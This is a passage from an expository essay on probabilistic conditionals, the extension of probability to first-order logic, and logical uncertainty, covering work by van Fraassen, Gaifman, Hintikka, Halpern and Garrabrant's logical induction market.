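The last column seems right, because each conditional has probability 1/3 and neither bears on the other, so we should expect 1/3 × 1/3. This approach also handles both of Schwarz's examples. "If it is even, it is even, and if it is odd, it is odd" always has the value 1, and adding a tautology to a conditional changes nothing. Other familiar laws also hold. For instance, the probability of "X or Y" is still the sum of the probabilities of X and Y minus the probability of "X and Y".

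A sentence like "if John is red-haired, he is a doctor, or if he is a doctor, he is red-haired" can never be false in the main three-valued logics that Égré, Rossi and Sprenger study. Gilio and colleagues consider this a limitation because nobody would accept either half. If each half has probability 0.1, Gilio and colleagues' formula gives the whole sentence an expected value of about 0.15.

Gilio and Sanfilippo also treat a conditional inside the "if" clause more plausibly than de Finetti does. Suppose one urn has 99 white balls and one black, and a second has 50 of each. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and we consider "if (the ball is white if it comes from the first urn), then it comes from the first urn". De Finetti's rule for nested conditionals reduces this to "if the ball is white and comes from the first urn, then it comes from the first urn", which is certain. Gilio and Sanfilippo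 instead give it the probability that the ball comes from the first urn. This is right, because knowing what the first urn contains doesn't tell us which urn was used.

They give up the idea that a conditional is a proposition. When A is false, the value of "if A then B" is a person's own probability of B given A, so two people with different probabilities assign different quantities to the same sentence. Given that the result is not a six, "if even, then six" is worth 0 if the result is 2 or 4, and 1/3 if it is odd, so the average over the five results is again 1/5.

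### An endless series of throws

In 1976 Bas van Fraassen found a way to keep both ordinary propositions and Stalnaker's thesis. Imagine throwing the die forever. The first throw represents the actual result, and an ordinary proposition is true of the series if it is true of the first throw. "If even, then six" is true if the first even throw in the series is a six. Its probability is the chance that this happens on the first throw, plus the chance that the first throw is odd and it happens on the second, and so on:

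```
1/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 + ... = 1/3
```

In general, the probability that B is true on the first throw where A is true is P(B|A). Every conditional is either true or false of each series, so classical logic applies to all compounds. "If even, then six, and if odd, then one" has probability 1/9 here too, since the first even throw and the first odd throw are independent. There are enough probability values because there are infinitely many series.

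This construction belongs to a family called conditional event algebras. *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* (Dambreville, 2004) describes the general idea as an operator that takes two ordinary propositions and produces an element of a separate, larger space. These algebras generally keep a form of the product rule, by which "A given B and C" together with "B given C" is the same as "A and B, given C". In practice, most allow only one level of conditioning, so a conditional cannot appear inside another.

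Van Fraassen's model allows nesting, and step 4 of Lewis's proof fails in it. If we learn that the actual result is not a six, we rule out a six on the first throw but not on later ones. "If even, then six" is now false if the first throw is 2 or 4, and has a 1/3 chance of being true if the first throw is odd, so its probability is 1/5 instead of the 0 that the thesis requires. To get 0, we would have to remove the six from every throw, which means building a new model. So the thesis holds in each model, but conditioning the old model does not produce the new one.

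The model proves that the thesis is consistent with classical logic and the ordinary rules of probability, though it can look like a trick because, if this throw is odd, a conditional about it depends on throws that will never happen. The triviality results show only that these conditionals cannot be propositions about the original six cases, or keep the same meaning for every probability function.

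### Import and export

In both van Fraassen's model and Gilio and Sanfilippo's theory, "if the result is not a six, then if it is even, it is a six" has probability 1/5. Import-export, the law that "if A, then if B then C" is equivalent to "if A and B, then C", therefore fails in both. Under this law the 1/5 would be 0, because no result is both a six and not a six.

Allan Gibbard's 1981 argument shows why this law is so hard to keep. Its premises are that "if" obeys import-export and modus ponens, and that "if A then B" is true whenever A logically implies B.

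1. "A → B" and A together imply B, so "if (A → B) and A, then B" is always true.
2. By import-export, "if A → B, then if A then B" is always true.
3. By modus ponens, "if A then B" is true whenever A → B is true.
4. Conversely, if "if A then B" is true, modus ponens rules out the case where A is true and B false, so A → B is true.

The conditional is therefore the material conditional, whose probability is generally not P(B|A). A two-valued conditional that satisfies Stalnaker's thesis must violate one of the assumptions, usually import-export.

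Before the 1980 US presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. Vann McGee pointed out that people would accept both "if a Republican wins, then if it isn't Reagan, it will be Anderson" and "a Republican will win". But they would reject "if it isn't Reagan, it will be Anderson", since Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee concluded that modus ponens fails for nested conditionals.

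Suppose Reagan has a 0.70 probability of winning, Carter 0.25 and Anderson 0.05. Then P(Anderson|not Reagan) is 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. Gilio and Sanfilippo's theory keeps modus ponens, but its value for the nested conditional is only (0.05 × 1 + 0.70 × 1/6)/0.75, or about 0.22. Yet everyone who knew the candidates would have called the conditional certain. Three-valued theories based on de Finetti's rule for nesting get this example right, because they reduce the sentence to "if a Republican other than Reagan wins, it will be Anderson". No theory so far handles the urns, the conjunctions and the election equally well.

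### A logic with its own conditional

Dambreville approached the problem from the side of logic, by adding a connective to classical logic before introducing any probabilities. It joins any two propositions A and B into a proposition (B|A), and can be nested without limit. His axioms for it are, in words:

- If A → B is a theorem, then "not A" is a theorem or (B|A) is.
- (B → C|A) implies (B|A) → (C|A).
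- (B|A) implies A → B.
- (not B|A) is equivalent to "not (B|A)".
- If (B|A) is equivalent to B, then (A|B) is equivalent to A.

B is logically independent of A if (B|A) is equivalent to B, so that supposing A makes no difference to B. The last axiom makes this relation symmetric. By two theorems, "(B|A) and A" is equivalent to "A and B", and (B|A) is independent of A. If the probabilities of logically independent propositions multiply, then P(A and B) = P((B|A)) × P(A), so the probability of (B|A) is P(B|A), which is Stalnaker's thesis. Dambreville proved that every probability function on ordinary propositions can be extended to the whole language in this way.

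Dambreville also showed that if import-export is added to his system as an axiom, any two propositions are incompatible, equivalent or independent, which is a purely logical version of Lewis's result. His logic therefore omits it. In his logic, conditioning on C also gives a different result from first restricting the ordinary probabilities to C and then extending them to conditionals. He called this "somewhat counter-intuitive", and van Fraassen accepted the same consequence.

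### What remains of the deduction theorem

By Dambreville's first and third axioms, if A is not contradictory, (B|A) is a theorem exactly when A → B is. So the deduction theorem holds when there are no other premises but fails when there are, even though we have a proposition or quantity for the conclusion.

The butler and gardener example was one such failure, and Gilio and colleagues give another involving a poker hand. Let A be "Jones's first card is not an ace" and B be "Jones's second card is an ace". Then "A or B" has a probability of about 0.93, but "if not A, then B" has a probability of only 3/51, or about 0.06.

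Égré, Rossi and Sprenger proved the full deduction theorem for a family of three-valued conditionals due to Richard Jeffrey. In their system, an argument is valid if the conclusion is false only when at least one premise is false. "If A then B" and A → B each follow from the other, because both are false only when A is true and B is false. The step from "A or B" to "if not A, then B" is therefore valid, although the probability falls from 0.93 for the premise to 0.06 for the conclusion. The deduction theorem holds in this system only because validity doesn't depend on how probable the conclusion is.

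Gilio and colleagues proved a "weak deduction theorem" for inferences that preserve probability. If the premises X make A certain, and X together with A make B certain, then X make "if A then B" certain, provided that X and A are consistent. This follows because X already make both A and B certain, so P(B|A) = 1. Conversely, if X make "if A then B" certain, then X and A together make B certain, again provided they are consistent.

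The extra condition that X make A certain removes most of the classical theorem's usefulness, because mathematicians suppose A without believing it, often in order to refute it. Chaining becomes valid if we add A to the premises, so that we may infer "C given A" from "C given B", "B given A" and A. But the added premise rules out the counterexample, because someone who is almost sure that a bird is a penguin can't also be almost sure that it flies if it is a bird.

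A more general version uses any condition W that A implies. If X makes both A and B certain given W, then X makes B certain given A, even if A is improbable. Cautious monotonicity is a special case, so we can use it to reason about birds without believing that there is a bird in front of us.

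## Probability for statements with quantifiers

So far, "a penguin is a bird" has stood for a conditional probability, for a bird picked at random from an aviary. Mathematicians would write it with a quantifier: for all x, if x is a penguin, then x is a bird. Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, adds such statements to propositional logic. It has names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all x" and "there is an x".

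Even the textbook argument "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" requires quantifiers. Propositional logic represents its three statements as separate letters, a, b and c, and c does not follow from a and b. David Chapman's essay *Probability theory does not extend logic* argues from such examples that Jaynes was wrong to present probability as an extension of logic in general. Cox's theorem covers "and", "or" and "not", which Chapman considers only a small part of logic. His objection is about what probability theory can express, so unlimited computing power would not answer it.

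### Snarks and fathers

One of Chapman's examples uses Lewis Carroll's imaginary monsters. The formula P(boojum|snark) = 0.4 is an imprecise way to write that a snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum, because "snark" is a category and only propositions have probabilities. The formula also doesn't require both terms to refer to the same monster, so someone could learn that Carlotta is a snark and conclude that Edward is probably not a boojum. The precise version is "for all x, P(x is a boojum|x is a snark) = 0.4", in which the quantifier is outside the probability and belongs to predicate logic.

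In another example, DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% probable that Harold is. It is also 99% probable that Arthur and Harold are different animals. How should this affect our belief that every vertebrate has only one father? Chapman wrote that such reasoning from the specific to the general is outside the scope of probability theory.

That seems wrong, because the bounds for uncertain premises already give an answer. Each of the three statements has a 1% probability of being false, so they are all true with a probability of at least 0.97. If they are all true, Edward is a vertebrate with two fathers, so the generalization has a probability of at most 0.03. (A biologist who started out almost certain of the generalization would not arrive at those three numbers, since a contaminated sample would be a more likely explanation of the tests.) But the calculation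 needs predicate logic to show that the three statements contradict the generalization, because propositional logic would represent the four statements as unrelated letters.

Van Horn conceded Chapman's main point, that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. He also said that Jaynes had failed to identify which logic it does extend. In a comment on his own site, Bayesium Analytics, he named classical propositional logic. He saw predicate logic as the tool for building mathematical models and reasoning about their properties.

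*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a 2016 reply to Chapman, concedes less. It points out that Jaynes made every probability conditional on background information, which can specify what "snark" refers to. It also treats "every vertebrate has only one father" and "every vertebrate has one or two fathers" as rival hypotheses, which we can compare using Bayes's rule. Scientists compare hypotheses this way, but whoever writes the background information must still connect the hypotheses with the data.

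Other defenders of Jaynes noted that quantifiers are unnecessary in a small world. If there are twenty birds and each has a name, "all birds are black" is a conjunction of twenty propositions, and weights on the about one million combinations of their truth values determine its probability. A relation between two objects needs one basic proposition for each pair. This answers Chapman's objection for any finite list of known objects, but no finite conjunction can replace a statement about all numbers.

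### Gaifman's condition

Haim Gaifman had solved the mathematical part of this problem in 1964. Suppose that every object has a name, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and that we have consistent probabilities for all sentences without quantifiers. Gaifman proved that there is exactly one way to extend them to all sentences of the language if we also require

```
P(for all x, F(x)) = limit of P(F(a₁) and F(a₂) and ... and F(aₙ)) as n grows
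```

The probability of "there is an x such that F(x)" is the corresponding limit for "or".

This agrees with Jaynes's policy of treating infinite sets only as limits of finite ones. Unlike the limit in his grid example, Gaifman's limit does not depend on how it is approached. Adding an instance to the conjunction cannot raise its probability, so the limit exists and is the same for every order of the instances.

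The condition also covers relations. Suppose there are infinitely many people, and for each ordered pair of them, a separate fair coin toss determines whether the first trusts the second.

- "Everyone trusts someone" has probability 1. A given person trusts at least one of the first m people with probability 1 − 1/2ᵐ, which approaches 1. So any finite number of people all trust someone with probability 1, and the limit is 1.
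- "There is someone whom everyone trusts" has probability 0. The first n people all trust a given person with probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0. So with probability 0 is any of the first m people trusted by all, and the limit is 0.

The two sentences differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Chapman regarded nested quantifiers as the source of predicate logic's power, and here sentences containing them have definite probabilities.

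Gaifman's condition assumes that every object has a name, which is not a law of logic. Without this assumption, F(a₁), F(a₂) and all the other instances could be true while some unnamed object is not F, so "All x are F" does not follow from its instances, even if there are infinitely many of them.

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss (1966) extended Gaifman's results to languages with infinitely long sentences. Such languages can express statements that no sentence of ordinary first-order logic can, such as "only finitely many ravens are white", which we can write as "none is, or exactly one is, or exactly two are" and so on without end.

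### Why generalizations get probability zero

The condition leads to trouble when we combine it with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule gives the first raven a probability of 1/2 of being black, the second 2/3 if the first was, and so on, so the first n ravens are all black with probability

```
1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)
```

As n grows, this approaches 0, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0. Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of 0, however many black ravens we see. Carnap's functions with a parameter λ give the same result for every λ above zero.

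A universal statement can still have a low probability when the population is finite. If there are N ravens and the first n are black, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1) that all N are black, as C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918. If the first thousand of a million ravens are black, this probability is about 0.001.

Carnap replied that we don't need laws to be probable, because we only ever rely on them for particular cases. After 999 black ravens, the next is black with probability 0.999, and someone who has to bet on it needs nothing more. This accurately describes what an engineer needs. But if "all ravens are black" has probability 0, then "some raven is not black" has probability 1, so we would have to be certain of an exception before looking at any ravens, which nothing in our information justifies.

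Harold Jeffreys, the physicist whose work first interested Jaynes in probability, argued that scientists do become confident of laws, so their priors for laws must be above zero. With Dorothy Wrinch, he proposed giving the possible laws a series of priors with a finite sum, with the larger ones for simpler laws. For the ravens, we can give the law a prior of 1% and use Laplace's rule for the other 99%:

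| Black ravens seen, with no exceptions | Next raven is black, by Laplace's rule | All are black, by Laplace's rule | All are black, if the law has a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.99 |

Gaifman's condition also holds in the last column, so it does not cause the zeros. It guarantees that the probability of any law with a positive prior approaches 1 if its instances keep turning out true. The probability of the law given its first n instances is P(law)/P(first n instances), and the condition makes the denominator approach the numerator.

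In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka found a more systematic way to give laws a positive prior. With the properties "raven" and "black", there are four kinds of object, such as black ravens and black things that aren't ravens. A complete general description of the world lists which of these kinds exist. There are 15 such descriptions, since at least one kind must exist, and 7 of them include no non-black ravens. If all 15 are equally probable, "all ravens are black" has a prior probability of 7/15.

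Suppose we then observe n objects, including every kind except non-black ravens. Two descriptions remain possible, one with three kinds and one with four. If, under each description, all proportions of the kinds it allows are equally probable, the law now has probability (n + 3)/(n + 6). This is 0.91 after 27 objects and 0.99 after 294. Hintikka's system also has a parameter that controls how quickly generalizations gain probability. As this parameter goes to infinity, the system turns into Carnap's and laws have probability 0 again.

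So probability theory is compatible with confidence in laws, but it doesn't determine how much confidence to start with. Hintikka's equal weights also depend on the vocabulary. If we add the property "large", there are eight kinds of object and 255 descriptions, and 63 of them include no non-black ravens, large or small. The prior of the law falls from 0.47 to 0.25, although we have learned nothing about ravens. Van Horn's counting had the same weakness in the example of the crimson ball.

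### "90% of birds fly" and "Tweety flies with probability 0.9"

Chapman's hardest question was what it means to nest probabilities and quantifiers in one another, for instance by giving probability 0.8 to "for all x, P(x is a boojum|x is a snark) = 0.4". Chapman wrote that in general nobody had an answer yet.

*An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (Halpern, 1990) separates two uses of the word "probability". "90% of birds fly" is about proportions. It is true or false in a single world, and we interpret it by putting weights on the objects in that world. "Tweety flies with probability 0.9" expresses a degree of belief. Tweety either flies or doesn't in any one world, so we interpret this statement by putting weights on many possible worlds.

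Neither kind of weight can replace the other. Which bird we pick at random has no effect on whether Tweety flies, so with weights on objects alone, "Tweety flies" can only have probability 0 or 1. With weights on worlds alone, we can't express the proportion of birds that fly as "for every bird, the probability that it flies is 0.9", because this is false as soon as we know of one penguin that can't fly, while it may still be true that 90% of birds fly.

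Halpern's combined logic allows both kinds of weight in one sentence. "With probability 0.8, 40% of snarks are boojums" means that the worlds in which 40% of snarks are boojums have a total weight of 0.8. Chapman's nested statement has this meaning if its inner probability is a proportion. Chapman also asked what happens if the true value is 0.400001. The statement about 40% is then strictly false, so it makes more sense to spread the weight over a range of proportions, as Jaynes did for the fraction of bad parts in a box.

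The combined logic does not tell us what to believe about a particular snark. Someone can consistently hold that 90% of birds fly and that Tweety flies with probability 0.2, perhaps because Tweety looks like a penguin. To infer the belief from the proportion, we must also assume that nothing we know sets Tweety apart from other birds. Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Halpern and Daphne Koller later derived this inference by giving equal weight to all worlds with the same number of objects. Their method yields 0.9 for Tweety, but like the equal weights that Carnap rejected, it doesn't let us learn from samples.

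There is also a limit on what anyone can prove in these logics. Ordinary first-order logic has a complete proof system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1929. Martín Abadi and Halpern proved that first-order logics of probability in general have none. A short argument shows why for the logic of proportions, if the language can say that two objects are identical:

1. Consider the sentence "some object has a positive weight, and no object has a smaller one". If that weight is 0.01, there are at most 100 objects, because the weights add up to 1. The sentence can therefore be true only in a finite world.
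2. Every finite world can make it true, since we can give all its objects equal weight.
3. So an ordinary first-order sentence is true in all finite worlds exactly when it follows from this one.
4. A complete proof system would therefore let us list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite world. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can do this.

Abadi and Halpern found that when weights are on worlds, a single property symbol is enough to rule out a complete system. When weights are on objects, it takes a relation symbol or identity to rule one out. If we set a maximum number of objects in advance, complete systems exist for both.

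Chapman was wrong that nested statements have no general interpretation, but right that probability combines less smoothly with predicate logic than with propositional logic, where Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo needed only four axioms about probability. When probability is combined with first-order logic, entailment (⊨) still has a clear definition, but no proof system (⊢) is both sound and complete for it. In practice, mathematicians work around this by stating the axioms of probability within a first-order set theory, where they can prove a great deal but not everything that is true.

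### Theorems that nobody has proved yet

All these systems require a theorem to have probability 1, even if nobody knows that it is a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, an example used in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), shows how unrealistic this is. When the paper was written, the hypothesis had much evidence in its favour but no proof. But if it follows from the axioms of mathematics, the rules of probability required anyone certain of those axioms to be certain of the hypothesis in 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

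Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what follows logically from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Suppose we know which program a computer runs but not what it will output. If we don't know the input, we have to observe something to find out. If we know the input but haven't done the calculation, for instance because the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can find out just by thinking. But probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is in fact even, "the digit is even" follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", even before we do the calculation. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognized it by 1950.

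No amount of effort would enable a reasoner to assign probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. We could use a program that calculated such probabilities to sort all sentences into two groups, with the theorems in one and the refutable sentences in the other, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. De Finetti's argument from betting doesn't help either, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that we don't can make us lose for certain.

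One remedy is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. But this rule doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when we need them.

### Jaynes on Gödel

Jaynes discussed a related result, one of Gödel's 1931 theorems, which implies that a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He explained this with an argument from the statistician R. A. Fisher. Every proposition follows from a contradiction, so contradictory axioms would let us deduce anything, including the statement that they are consistent. The argument shows why a system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless, but Gödel proved that no such proof exists if the system is consistent. Jaynes admitted that logicians would not accept the argument as a proof of the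 full theorem.

He also suggested that his robot could test premises for consistency. Probabilities conditional on contradictory premises do not exist, so a program that tries to calculate them will crash. If it prints valid numbers, the premises are consistent. This works for propositional premises, where the program can check every case, but no program can always determine in finite time whether premises with quantifiers are consistent.

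Gödel also proved that such a system leaves some sentences undecided. Jaynes compared this to two witnesses who contradict each other and then die. We know one of them was lying, but we can never find out which. In his view, deciding an undecidable sentence requires more information than the axioms provide, and calls for "inference rather than deduction".

The comparison works for sentences that the axioms leave undecided, because the rules of probability allow these to have any value from 0 to 1. It does not apply to the digits of π, because the axioms determine every digit. Jaynes's rules therefore require certainty about each digit, and no new information would remove this difficulty.

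### An impossibility result

Even a reasoner who knew all theorems could not have everything one might want. It seems natural to require that a sentence has probability 1 only if the premises prove it. Scott Garrabrant's *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves that no coherent system of conditional probabilities can satisfy this for all consistent sets of premises, including infinite ones. The idea is to collect an endless supply of evidence against a sentence s without ever refuting it:

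1. Start with a sentence s that the premises leave open, and suppose that its probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a sentence r that would still be open if s were true. Given s, either r or "not r" has a probability of at most 1/2. Call that one t, and add the premise "if s, then t".
3. If s is false, the new premise is automatically true. If s is true, the premise had a probability of at most 1/2. So by Bayes's rule, adding it at least halves the odds on s.
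4. Repeat this forever, with a new r each time. Ten steps reduce even odds to 1 in 1,024 or less, and infinitely many reduce them to zero.

"Not s" then has probability 1. But the premises don't prove it, because every t was chosen to be compatible with s and the earlier premises.

One reply is that a good system need not accept every infinite set of premises, especially one that no program could list. This seems right for actual reasoners, who have only finitely many premises at a time. The requirement is also doubtful because it conflicts with Gaifman's condition. If a law has a positive prior and we add all its instances as premises, Gaifman's condition gives the law probability 1, although the instances do not prove it.

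### A market in mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and four co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then asked how a reasoner with limited time should revise its probabilities as proofs come in, rather than requiring the probabilities to be right from the start. Their answer weakens de Finetti's standard of coherence.

They imagine a market that is open every day, forever. Each day someone announces more theorems. On day n, for example, these could be all the theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. The market then sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence. A share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities.

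A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. A program must be able to compute the trades for day n in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's holdings under every truth assignment consistent with the theorems announced so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit, so that a finite risk brings unlimited gains. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits them.

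Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy a share every day and, once the theorem had been announced, gain 50 cents on each share. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is a theorem but A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, one share of each together cost 50 cents and are worth at least a dollar, even if nobody ever proves either sentence on its own.

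Quantifiers need no special treatment in this market. Truth assignments treat a sentence such as "for all x, F(x)" as a basic proposition, and the axioms for "all" and "some" are among the announced theorems. The traders never examine a sentence's internal structure, as Chapman thought a reasoner must, but they can learn from the announced theorems how sentences are related.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can calculate prices that satisfy the criterion. The program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain. Such prices exist because the trades must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. With continuous trading, they neither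 buy nor sell at some price in between.

Many properties follow from the criterion:

| Sentences | Prices |
|---|---|
| Any sentence | Settle down in the long run, and the final prices obey the rules of probability |
| A series of theorems that a program can write down quickly | The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof |
| A series of groups in which exactly one sentence is true | The prices in the nth group on day n add up to nearly 1 |
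| A series whose truth values look random to the traders | Approach the proportion that are true |
| Sentences that the axioms leave open | Settle strictly between 0 and 1 |

The second row means that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any single input, running the program proves it. If the market kept underpricing these single-input statements, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect the profit and buy the next. No trader can exploit the market, so it must eventually price such statements close to 1 long before anyone has run the program on those inputs. "Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

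The fourth row covers the digits of π. If no trader can predict very late digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, a probability of 0.1, whereas the ordinary rules require 0 or 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the same prices also come to reflect empirical observations, given enough time.

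These results are impressive for a single criterion, but almost all of them concern the long run. Prices that satisfy the criterion still satisfy it if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. We therefore cannot use the criterion to judge whether today's probability for a particular conjecture is reasonable. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound, many people became more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Garrabrant and colleagues begin by asking how much more confident one should become, but their theory does not give a number. They present their algorithm as a theoretical ideal. It is far too slow to use, nobody can calculate in general how long its prices take to become accurate, and it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about.

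The final prices also violate Gaifman's condition. One example is the sentence "no proof in arithmetic ends in a contradiction". If arithmetic is consistent, we can verify this for each proof separately, so every instance is a theorem and its price approaches 1. Gaifman's condition would then give the general sentence probability 1. But arithmetic cannot prove the general sentence, by Gödel's theorem, so its price settles below 1.

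No better algorithm could avoid this conflict. Simple arithmetical statements such as "7 is prime" are provable if true and refutable if false, so they have probability 1 or 0. Gaifman's condition extends this to sentences with one quantifier, then to those with two, and so on, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. No program's outputs can converge to the right answer for all of these sentences, even if it can revise each answer many times. A computable method therefore cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition and also have the probabilities it converges to be coherent.
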